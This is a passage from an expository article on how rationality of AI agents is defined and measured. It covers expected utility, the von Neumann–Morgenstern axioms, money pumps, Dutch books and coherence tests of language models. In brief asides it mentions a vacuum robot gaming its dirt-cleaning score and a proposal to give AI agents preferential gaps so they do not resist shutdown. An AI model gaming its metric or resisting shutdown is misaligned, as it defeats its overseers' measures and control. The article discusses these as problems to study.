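# Operational definitions of rationality for artificial agents

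## What a definition of rationality must specify before it can be measured

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a chess program, or a language model that browses the web and runs code. Calling an agent rational means, roughly, that it acts well given what it wants and what it knows. Testing that claim requires an operational definition, which states what to observe and how to calculate a verdict or score from the observations. Researchers have proposed many such definitions but agreed on none. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, found no unified account of what a rational agent is, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found a similar lack of agreement about the word "agent".

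Most proposals start from instrumental rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines this as something a person displays insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking, for whom it would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps to quit.

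The AI counterpart comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* (1995), which makes rationality depend on four things: the measure of success, what the agent has perceived so far, what it already knows about its environment, and the actions open to it. A rational agent takes the action it can expect to score highest on the measure, given what it has perceived and what it knows. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) still presents this as the established account.

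### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot has one parcel and a choice of two routes. If it takes the slow route, it always delivers the parcel, but late. The fast route crosses a narrow footbridge, where the robot has an 80% chance of crossing safely and delivering promptly, and a 20% chance of tipping over and breaking the parcel. The streets, the bridge and the weather make up the robot's environment. The possible outcomes are prompt delivery, late delivery and a broken parcel.

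A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Here the numbers are 10 for prompt, 7 for late and 0 for broken. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The slow road has an expected utility of 7. The bridge has 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the robot should take it. "Always take the bridge" is a policy, a rule (possibly a random one) that maps what the agent observes to what it does.

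This advice is still good even though it ends in a broken parcel one time in five. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off a passing airliner. He was unlucky, but nobody would call him irrational. Luck can also make an irrational decision succeed. The *Decision Theory FAQ* gives the example of King Carl of Sweden, who attacked a Russian army about ten times the size of his own in 1700 and won. Most historians still call the attack irrational, because it was almost certain to fail.

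The robot also shows why rationality is worth measuring. With these utilities, the two routes are equally good when the bridge works 70% of the time. Someone who has established that the robot maximises this utility function can therefore predict that it will cross a bridge it has never seen if that bridge works 75% of the time, and go round if it works 65% of the time. A list of its past routes does not provide this prediction. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, likewise justify attributing goals to AI systems on the grounds that it helps explain and predict what they do. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, agree that prediction depends on attributing goals, but doubt that anyone can measure goal pursuit objectively.

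Safety is another motive. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) want to monitor how strongly models pursue goals, because a system has to pursue a goal very hard before it will use unsafe means to reach it.

### Six things to fix

The verdict in favour of the bridge depends on six decisions: which behaviour to observe, which goal to judge it by, what to compare it with, which environments to use, what resources to allow, and how to turn the comparison into a score. Changing any one of these decisions can reverse the verdict, even if the robot stays the same.

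A definition must specify which behaviour is observed, because the same robot can pass or fail depending on what is recorded. Suppose the bridge works on 90% of dry days and 50% of wet ones, and a quarter of days are wet, so it still works 80% of the time overall. The robot has a rain sensor but crosses whatever the reading. An inspector who logs only its routes passes it, because crossing brings an average of 8 and the slow road would have brought 7. If the inspector also logs the sensor readings, the robot fails, because on wet days it accepts an expected 5 when it could have a sure 7. Russell and Norvig describe an agent by a table with one entry for every sequence of things it might perceive, and filling in that table requires the sensor readings as well as the routes. Nobody can complete the table for a realistic agent, so every test samples from it.

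Someone outside the agent can set its goal, or the evaluator can infer the goal from what the agent does. If the parcel holds glass vials for a hospital, and breaking them has a utility of −10, the bridge has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and the slow road is the better choice. Russell and Norvig wanted outside observers to set the performance measure, since an agent that graded itself could delude itself about how well it had done. But outside observers can also choose a bad measure. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* describes a vacuum cleaner scored by the amount of dirt it cleans up. It gets the highest score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt back out and cleaning it up again.

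Inferring the goal brings a different problem. Suppose a second robot always takes the slow road. It may share the hospital's strong aversion to breakage, or it may have the original goal and believe that the bridge works only 60% of the time. Either way, the bridge is worth 6 to it, and it takes the same route. Levine (2026) makes the general point in *Math for AI Safety* that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world.

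A definition must also specify the reference standard, the behaviour or score with which the evaluator compares the agent. Suppose a flood loosens the planks overnight and the true odds fall to 60%, while the robot's map still shows 80%. Given its information, the robot is right to cross, and Russell and Norvig's definition counts the crossing as rational. Given the true odds, crossing is the worse choice, with an expected score of 6 against 7 for the alternative. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) uses this second standard. It defines an action as perfectly rational if it maximises the true value function, even if nobody knows what that function is. Qian, Storkey and He accept that an agent can be rational relative to its beliefs and still act suboptimally. They argue that the training of modern systems is mostly a black box,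 so working out what an agent was capable of may be intractable, and that its behaviour is what affects people. That seems a fair reason to report the objective score, but the score does not distinguish ignorance from bad judgement.

A verdict also holds only for some range of environments. If the robot moves to a town whose footbridge works 60% of the time and keeps crossing it, the policy that was best at home loses a point on every trip, even if the robot has an accurate map. Levine's example is a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat increases its output, which lowers the temperature further. Helmert (2026), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, changes both the environment and the goal. His cleaning robot is perfectly rational if it earns a point for each dirty room it cleans and nothing else alters the world. The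 same program is not perfectly rational if it loses a point for every dirty room at each step and one of the rooms can become dirty by itself.

A definition must specify whether to count the resources an agent uses in deciding, such as time. Suppose there is a third route, safe and nearly as quick as the bridge, with a utility of 9. The robot would have to search its map for ten minutes to find it, and the delay would lower the utility by 2. An evaluator who ignores the search would fault the robot for taking the bridge, which has a utility of 8, but one who subtracts the loss from the delay would approve, because the third route then yields only 7. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) extends the point to the money and human attention an agent may use, and the risk it may take on, in deciding what to do.

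The amount of reasoning a real system is allowed can greatly change its rationality score. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) scores a language model by the utility it loses compared with a perfectly rational counterpart, so 0 is perfect. On a set of school mathematics problems, the small open model Tülu-3-8B lost 0.858 when it had to answer without written reasoning, 0.152 with 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, and 0.123 with 2,048. A rationality score for such a model means little unless the reasoning allowance is reported with it.

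The scoring rule is the easiest of the six to overlook. The earlier robot crosses in all weathers, while the best policy crosses on dry days and goes round on wet ones, for an average of 8.5. The robot makes the best choice on 75% of days. It averages 8, which is 94% of the best policy's average. A robot that chose by tossing a coin would average 7.5, so on a scale where the coin scores 0% and the best policy scores 100%, our robot scores 50%. With a pass mark of 90%, it passes only when scored as a percentage of the best policy's average.

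The 94% is also the least trustworthy of these figures, because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every utility raises the percentage to 97%, even though the robot's choices are no better or worse than before. The gap of 0.5, which decision theorists call regret, stays the same under that change, but multiplying every utility by the same positive number makes it larger or smaller. Neither change affects the comparison with the coin.

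### Capability, goal-directedness and good goals

Capability is what an agent can do when it makes full use of its skills and resources. Russell and Norvig distinguish it from rationality with the example of a pedestrian hit by a cargo door that falls from a plane. Radar that detects falling doors, or a steel cage, would have made the pedestrian more successful but no more rational. Measures in use often fail to separate the two. For problems with checkable answers, Qian and He give the rational counterpart a perfect score. On hard competition mathematics, the small model Llama-3.1-8B fell short of that score by 0.997 out of 1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell short by 0.431. Qian and He conclude that reasoning becomes less rational as tasks get harder. A simpler reading is that the models could not solve the problems, and by the textbook definition a model that does its best and fails is not being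 irrational.

Arghal and colleagues interpret a similar pattern more cautiously. They had a language model navigate grids of open squares and walls to reach a goal square, and compared each move with an optimal policy from a standard search algorithm. The share of optimal moves fell as the grids got larger and had more walls. Since the goal stayed the same, the fall may reflect limited ability rather than weaker pursuit of the goal. They name capability as a confounder for all tests of this kind.

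Goal-directedness is the degree to which pursuing a goal explains an agent's behaviour or takes up its effort. Everitt and colleagues define it as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal. A robot that heads for the bridge in every storm, and sets out again each time it tips over, is extremely goal-directed but chooses badly.

Instrumental rationality is separate from whether the agent's goal is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman who wants nuclear war above all, knows that pressing a button will start one, and intends to press it. His attitudes fit together perfectly. Levine gives the example of a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb equally well. A high score for instrumental rationality is therefore no evidence that a system is safe, and if the system has bad goals, a high score is a reason for alarm.

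### Reliability and construct validity

Even after an evaluator has fixed all six components, the resulting test may be a poor one. Psychologists' two standard terms for a test's quality are reliability and construct validity. A test is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result. It has construct validity to the degree that it measures the property its users say it measures.

Reliability depends partly on the number of trials. An evaluator who watches ten crossings of the 80% bridge will, about one time in eight, see six or fewer successes and wrongly conclude that the slow road is better. Watching more trips makes this error less likely. Researchers often don't check whether their results could be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

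Repeating a test does not help if it measures the wrong thing. Qian and He also scored open-ended conversation, where a model has to judge the answers. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.122 when it judged itself and 0.402 when a larger outside model judged it. The margins of error were about 0.02, so each figure is fairly repeatable, but they cannot both be accurate measures of the model's irrationality. Qian and He suspect that models prefer their own responses, and they note that extra rounds of judging do not remove a judge's bias.

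The same review of 445 benchmarks, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), found widespread gaps in construct validity. For a measure of rationality, the most important part of construct validity is predictive validity (whether scores forecast behaviour outside the test), because the measure's purpose is prediction. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites medical research in which high scores on exam-style benchmarks did not predict how models performed on real clinical records.

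### Three families of definition

The definitions researchers have tried fall into three families. Consistency accounts, which come from economics, test whether any single utility function could explain all of an agent's choices. Goal-relative accounts, such as Russell and Norvig's, compare an agent's actions with what pursuing a particular goal would require. Bounded accounts judge an agent against what its limits allow or, in the strictest version, against the best program its machine could run. They go back to Herbert Simon, who argued that people with limited time, knowledge and computing power settle for the first option that is good enough.

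## Expected utility as a definition, and when it rules anything out

An evaluator who uses a consistency account does not need to know the agent's goal in advance. In the earlier example, the delivery robot's utilities of 10, 7 and 0 were given. Here the evaluator starts from the robot's choices and looks for utilities that fit them, and the robot fails if there are none.

### Four axioms and a theorem

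The usual conditions come from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They concern preferences between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Crossing the bridge is a lottery between prompt delivery and a broken parcel, and the slow road is a lottery with one certain outcome. Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), treats a preference as a disposition to choose, which makes each condition, or axiom, a claim about behaviour.

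Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a robot prefers neither a late parcel nor an on-time one in a dented box. It violates completeness unless it is indifferent between the two.

Transitivity requires that an agent who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z. A robot that ranks prompt delivery above late delivery, and late delivery above a broken parcel, must rank prompt delivery above a broken parcel.

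If an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, continuity requires it to prefer some gamble between X and Z to getting Y for certain, and to prefer Y to some other gamble between them. Our robot prefers a bridge that works 80% of the time to the slow road, and the slow road to a bridge that works 60% of the time. A robot that refused every bridge with any chance of a breakage, even one in a billion, would violate continuity.

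Independence requires that an agent that prefers X to Y still prefers X when both are mixed with the same probability of the same third possibility. Suppose the customer may cancel before the robot sets out. Cancellation has the same result whichever route the robot has planned, so it gives the robot no reason to change its plan. A robot violates independence if it plans the slow road when the delivery is certain to go ahead, but the bridge when there is a 75% chance of cancellation.

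Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least as high as that of Y.

We can work out the robot's utilities from its choices. If we give a broken parcel a utility of 0 and prompt delivery a utility of 10, we can vary the reliability of the bridge until the robot is indifferent between the two routes. If that happens at 70%, late delivery has a utility of 7. Two other starting numbers would give the same predictions. The robot need not calculate anything because, as Bales points out, an agent can behave as if it maximised expected utility whatever goes on inside it.

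Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage later proved a similar theorem that constructs both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley explains in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Suppose an observer offers the robot a choice between two bets with the same prize, one that pays if the bridge holds and one that pays if a coin lands heads. A robot that takes the first bet considers the bridge more likely to hold than the coin is to land heads. Finer comparisons can put a number on the robot's probability for the bridge. For example, ten coin tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. If the robot does not care which sequence it bets on, and prefers betting on the bridge to betting on any 819 of them but not to betting on any 820, then its probability that the bridge will hold is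 about 80%.

A robot that always takes the slow road may strongly dislike breakages, or it may doubt that the bridge will hold. Side bets of this kind can distinguish between these explanations, but only if the prize is worth the same to the robot whether or not the bridge holds.

### Making an inconsistent agent pay

The theorems describe agents that satisfy the axioms but give no reason to satisfy them. One popular reason is that an agent that violates them can lose money for nothing. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines a professor choosing between three contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth a $500 cut, but prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the lower rank. The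 professor holds A. The dean offers C in exchange for A and $20, then B for C and $20, then A for B and $20. The professor accepts each time and ends up with the original contract, $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same offers.

A professor who knows that exactly these three offers are coming can avoid losing $60 for nothing. They can predict that they would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave them back at A and $60 poorer, which is worse than stopping at C. So they pay $20 for C, which they prefer to A, and refuse the next swap.

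Gustafsson therefore changes the order. The dean first asks for $20 to go away and leave the professor with A. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer a free swap of A for B, and if the professor refuses that too, a free swap of A for C. The professor reasons backwards. They would accept C at the last offer, so refusing the second offer means getting C. They prefer B to C, so they would accept the second offer. Refusing to pay therefore means getting B, and the professor prefers A to B even after paying $20. So they pay $20 to keep a contract they already had, even though they know the whole scheme.

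This argument needs several assumptions:

- The professor knows every offer in advance and correctly predicts their own later choices.
- At each offer, they consider only what they can still get, and ignore what they have already turned down.
- They accept any free swap for a contract they prefer, and would pay at least a small amount for it, here $20.
- Their preferences do not change along the way.
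- They regard "contract A" and "contract A when I could have had it for free" as the same outcome.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free, and preferences that would force someone to do so in any possible situation are irrational, however unlikely that situation is.

Because of the last assumption, Gustafsson does not have to show that cyclic preferences cause trouble in practice. They sometimes do, even when nobody is trying to exploit the agent. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in which someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and wastes a lot of money on taxis.

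### Why every policy can pass

Whether an agent's preferences form a cycle can depend on what we assume counts as the same outcome. Bales describes an agent that starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences look cyclic, but it may prefer a banana to an apple at the first moment, a carrot to a banana at the second, and an apple to a carrot at the third. In that case, it paid three pennies in total and got what it wanted each time.

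The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows that a similar reinterpretation works for any behaviour at all. Call everything the agent has observed and done so far its history, h. Suppose its policy picks one action after each history. Now define a utility function that depends on both the history and the next action, a:

U(h, a) = 1 if a is the action that the policy picks after h, and 0 otherwise.

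If the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, T, the policy receives a utility of 1 at every step regardless of chance, so its total is T, the highest possible. The policy therefore maximises expected utility, and any policy that ever acts differently receives less. If the policy sometimes picks actions at random, assigning 1 to every action it might pick also makes it maximise expected utility, though other policies may tie with it.

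The construction uses no fact about the policy, so it works equally well for a chess champion and for the creature that just twitches in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021). The axioms don't exclude the twitching creature either. Continuity and independence concern lotteries, and an observer who sees only which history the agent brought about never sees it choose between lotteries. The observer is left with an ordering of histories, and can always put the history that occurred at the top.

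A utility function of this kind cannot predict anything, because writing it down requires already knowing what the agent would do after every history.

Bales notes that expected utility theory remains uninformative if an observer restricts an agent's utilities but not its probabilities. For example, a robot that assigns very low utility to breakages but keeps crossing a rotten bridge could still be maximizing expected utility if it is certain each time that the bridge will hold.

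### Restricting what utility may depend on

The definition can exclude some policies if it limits what the utility function may depend on. Wentworth and Lorell (2024) prove this for a simple limit in *A simple toy coherence theorem*. In their setting, the agent's current state and action fully determine its next state at each step, and only the final state has value.

Suppose a robot can stay where it is or move to any other room in a building each minute, and only its location at noon matters. Its policy is always to stay put. From the kitchen it could reach the office but ends up in the kitchen, so if the policy is optimal, the kitchen must be worth at least as much as the office. The same reasoning starting from the office shows that the office must be worth at least as much as the kitchen, so the two are equal. This applies to every pair of rooms, so the policy is optimal only if all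 final rooms are equally good, in which case every policy is optimal. By contrast, a robot that always goes to the kitchen maximises a utility function that ranks the kitchen first.

The general proof works backwards from the end. Let V(S, t) be the value of the best final state that the agent can still reach from state S at time t. At every time before the last,

V(S, t) = the maximum of V(S′, t + 1) over all states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step.

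A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a reachable state with the highest V. If an optimal policy moves to A rather than B from one state, and to B rather than A from another state at the same moment, then A and B must have equal V, and the final states it reaches from them must be equally good. If a chain of such equalities links every final state, the policy fits only a utility function that values them all equally. Otherwise, Wentworth and Lorell sort the final states into groups of equal value and rank the groups to match the policy's choices, which gives a utility function that fits the policy and does not value all final states equally.

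Wentworth and Lorell have to restrict rewards at earlier steps, because an observer who could choose those rewards freely could again reward whatever the agent does. They conclude that the usual complaint that anything is a utility maximiser misses the point, because the useful question is whether an agent maximises utility over some specific kind of thing.

Their test is easy to pass, though. A robot that leaves the cellar but stays put in every other room passes, because it could value the cellar less than the other rooms. The evaluator also has to see what the robot does from several starting points. If she only sees it start in the kitchen and stay there, she can't rule out that it prefers the kitchen.

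An agent can fail the test without being foolish. A robot that never moves might be saving its battery, and would fail only because the evaluator left battery charge out of the description of the final state. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the result should extend to agents that are only approximately optimal. They also say that their proof no longer holds when the agent is uncertain which state it is in, which is the usual situation outside toy models.

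Researchers have suggested other restrictions. The forum post *What do people mean when they say that something will become more...*, about how one agent can be closer than another to maximising utility, favours preferences that stay the same over time and do not flip when something trivial changes. Someone who prefers a red apple at odd hours and a green one at even hours would violate the first condition, and a trader could profit from them. But a reader objected that people want food only at some hours, and that a restaurant does not exploit them by selling them dinner.

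Gustafsson's rule is to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He applies it to someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle if staying at home is always the same outcome, but not if staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering is a separate outcome because it is cowardly and the person cares about that. Gustafsson allows the distinction because it is reasonable to care about cowardice. The rule is awkward for an experimenter, who needs a view about what an agent may reasonably care about before she can test whether the agent is rational.

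### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Even when the evaluator has settled what counts as an outcome, it may seem that any agent that avoids pointless losses must maximise expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, wrote in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019) of "a large family of coherence theorems" that link avoiding self-defeating choices to consistency.

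Thornley replies that no theorem establishes this. Such a theorem would have to show that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless some utility function represents the agent. A dominated strategy is worse than an available alternative in some way that the agent cares about and better in none. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only the agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem is about policies that no other policy dominates, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments are meant to establish the claim, but they rest on assumptions that an agent might not meet.

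According to Thornley, the weak point is completeness. An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have a preferential gap. Adding a small bonus to one option shows which. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be undecided when the egg comes with a dollar. No utility function can represent the second person's preferences, because it would have to assign the egg and the album the same number, and the egg with a dollar would then have a higher number than the album, even though the person doesn't prefer it.

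Repeated choices can reveal an inconsistency. Suppose the person chooses the egg over the album plus a dollar, and on another occasion, starting afresh, chooses the album over the egg plus a dollar. If more money is always better, no fixed utility function fits both choices, though one could fit either choice alone.

A dealer could try to exploit the person with the egg by offering the album for it, then offering to sell the egg back for the album plus a dollar. The person might accept both offers, since neither goes against a preference, and so lose a dollar, but they don't have to. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, a person who has traded the egg for the album keeps the album, because the egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg they gave up. If an agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers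 are coming and can predict its own choices, the policy protects it from every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences and never makes it act against a preference.

Gustafsson has a cleverer pump that works on cautious people. Suppose a difference of $2 doesn't close the gap between the egg and the album. The dealer makes up to four offers, and stops when the egg's owner accepts one: keep the egg for $1, keep it for $2, swap it for the album, or swap it for the album and pay $1. An owner who refuses all four keeps the egg for free. At the last offer, either choice is permissible. Refusing the third offer therefore risks paying $1 for an album they could have had for free, and can't lead to anything they prefer to the free album, so a cautious owner would accept it. The choice at the second offer is then between keeping the egg for $2 and getting the album for free, and either is permissible.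 Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying $2 for the egg, and can't lead to anything they prefer to keeping it for $1, so a cautious owner pays $1 to keep an egg they already own.

Thornley's policy defeats this pump too. An owner who has refused to keep the egg for $1 will never agree to keep it for $2, so refusing the first offer carries no such risk. Gustafsson would object that a rational agent ignores past offers and considers only the options that remain. This principle has some appeal as an account of what rationality requires, but it is much weaker as a prediction about machines, because a program can easily remember what it has turned down, and a program that does so loses nothing.

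Another reply is that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is too demanding. A commenter on the post proved a small theorem that if an agent has a price for switching between any two possible worlds, and no sequence of switches can pump money from it, then its preferences contain no three-step cycle. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. The commenter agreed that requiring a price for every switch already assumes completeness, and that there are no coherence theorems on Thornley's definition. But they thought the definition odd, since people who describe a theorem in plain English often leave out some of its conditions.

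Ryan Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences must violate transitivity if it accepts that one should not disprefer an option that never does worse than its alternative. Thornley's guarantee assumes transitive strict preferences, so an agent that relies on the guarantee may have to give up that innocent-looking principle.

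Some researchers think the drawback is worth accepting. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) say that expected utility theory is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency, and suggest designing tool-like AI systems whose preferences are locally consistent but don't fit any overall utility function. Thornley has since proposed giving AI agents preferential gaps so that they don't resist shutdown.

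### Whether capable systems will avoid exploitation

Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness does succeed when the aim is to model how advanced AI systems behave, but rejects the wider argument that such systems will avoid exploitation and will therefore maximise expected utility. One reason is that no money pump works against agents that violate continuity. An agent that refuses to run any risk of a terrible outcome will pay a penny to avoid a 10%, 1% or even 0.01% chance of it. This may be extravagant, but the agent lowers its risk with every penny, so it never suffers a guaranteed loss.

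Avoiding every money pump may also not be worth the effort. An agent loses money to one only if somebody knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to offer. Fraud, threats and better information work just as well against an agent with perfectly consistent preferences. Consistency also takes computation and training effort that developers could spend on other skills. Bales gives the example of company boards, which often decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, their board has cyclic preferences. Yet companies with such boards survive in highly competitive markets.

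Bales still expects some pressure towards consistency, strongest in situations that a system meets often or where someone is likely to exploit it. If that is right, a test of only familiar choices will make a system look more consistent than it is elsewhere, so an evaluator should include unfamiliar ones.

### Fixing the outcomes in advance

An experimenter testing for expected utility therefore has to decide what counts as an outcome before she looks at the data. She has to state whether the time, the route, the agent's own actions and the offers it turned down may affect utility. If she decides afterwards, she can always use Shah's construction, and no agent can fail. She also has to establish the agent's beliefs, either by telling it the odds and checking that it accepts them or by measuring its probabilities with side bets. To detect gaps and reversals in its preferences, she needs fresh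 runs from several starting points, with small bonuses added to some of the options. Because she will only ever have finitely many choices, she also needs a test that those choices could fail.

If an agent fails the test, the evaluator may reasonably suspect that she described the outcomes badly. She can then write a better description and test it on new choices. For example, she might now think that the agent that paid three pennies to get its apple back wants a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. To check, she can run the trades again and, at the second moment, offer it an apple for its carrot and a penny. The agent will refuse if she is right, but pay if its preferences are cyclic.

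## Testing whether choices are consistent with some utility function

The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage apply to every choice an agent could face, but an evaluator sees only a finite number of choices. *Revealed Rationality* (Isaiah Andrews, 2026) points out that some axioms, such as continuity, place no restriction on choices from a finite set of options. Suppose a robot has refused bridges that work 80%, 99% and 99.9% of the time. It may refuse every bridge with any risk, which would violate continuity, or it may accept one that works 99.99% of the time, and a longer list of refusals would still leave open whether it would accept a safer bridge.

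Andrews proposes using theorems about finite records instead. Each theorem gives a condition that an agent's recorded answers satisfy if and only if some probability measure, some utility function, or a pair of the two could explain them all. If a record satisfies the condition, no other test of that record can show that the agent falls short of that standard. The evaluator only compares the agent's answers with one another, so she doesn't need to know the right answers.

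### Betting against stated probabilities

Bruno de Finetti published the simplest of these theorems in 1937. Suppose an agent states a probability for each of several events and will take either side of a bet at the corresponding odds. A Dutch book is a set of such bets on which the agent loses money whatever happens. De Finetti proved that no Dutch book exists if and only if some probability measure agrees with all the stated probabilities.

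Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain. It will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. A bettor sells the agent half of each ticket, for 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. Exactly one of the tickets will pay out, so the bettor pays the agent 0.50 whether or not it rains and keeps 0.05.

In general, let the stated probabilities of n events be p₁, ..., pₙ, and let the bettor stake bᵢ on event i, with a negative stake for a bet against it. If outcome ω occurs, the bettor's profit is

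profit(ω) = Σᵢ bᵢ (1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ),

where 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if event i happens in outcome ω and 0 otherwise. The sure-loss score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee when the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1:

L(p) = the maximum, over all b with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1, of the minimum over ω of profit(ω).

In the rain example, the best stakes are −0.5 on each event, and the score is 0.05. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, show that the score also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. It is the smallest number such that changing each probability by at most that much can make them coherent. Here, changing each by 0.05 gives 0.55 and 0.45, which sum to 1. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) traces scores of this kind to work by Schervish and colleagues in 2002. Linear programming can compute them.

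Language models do give answers like these. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) lists several from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered each question in a separate chat with its reasoning set to low. It gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that a non-Democrat would win, for a score of 0.025. It gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. A bettor can make at least 0.1 per unit staked by betting on the 70% threshold being met and against the 75% threshold being met, since Russia can't meet the second without meeting the first. The model also gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, and a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures".

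Andrews and Sarkar measured the score on 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. Four ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one, and the model gave a probability for each in a separate session. The average score over 100 cases ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making a typical set of Mistral Small 3.2's 14 probabilities coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

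The more coherent models also tended to forecast better, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

The score also depends heavily on how the evaluator asks. For GPT-OSS-120B, adding an irrelevant note to the question could raise it tenfold. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" raised it, and one of the largest increases came from a note saying that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Asking for all 14 probabilities at once brought the score almost to zero. Chance variation can't explain much of the incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were identical across five repeats. The model seems able to give coherent answers when given all the questions together, but doesn't do so when given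 them one at a time. To measure what users will get, an evaluator should ask the questions one at a time, as most users do.

She also has to choose events that are logically related. Probabilities for rain and for a rail strike can't produce a Dutch book, however unreasonable they are. Adding events to the set can raise the score but never lower it, so scores from different sets are not comparable.

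### What purchases reveal

The corresponding test for preferences uses purchases. The evaluator gives the agent an income and a price for each good, and the agent spends the income on a bundle of goods. If it buys bundle X when it could have afforded bundle Y, it reveals a preference for X over Y. The preference is strict if Y would have cost less than X, because the agent could have bought Y and had money left for more goods. If the agent reveals a preference for X over Y and for Y over Z, it indirectly reveals a preference for X over Z.

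Under the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), an agent that has revealed a preference for X over Y, directly or through a chain of choices, must never reveal a strict preference for Y over X.

Suppose an agent has an income of 10. When the first good costs 1 and the second costs 2, it buys 2 units of the first and 4 of the second, written (2, 4). When the prices are swapped, it buys (4, 2). Each purchase costs 10, but (4, 2) would have cost only 8 at the first prices, and (2, 4) would have cost only 8 at the second. The agent has therefore revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other, which violates GARP. It buys more of whichever good is more expensive, and spends 20 on two bundles that it could have bought for 16 in the opposite order.

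The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if the agent could have been maximising a utility function that is continuous, never falls as the quantities rise, and is concave, which roughly means that extra units add less and less. His proof reduces the question to a finite list of inequalities. If the agent buys bundle xₜ at prices pₜ, the purchases pass if there are numbers Uₜ (the utility of each bundle) and λₜ > 0 (the value of an extra unit of income) such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

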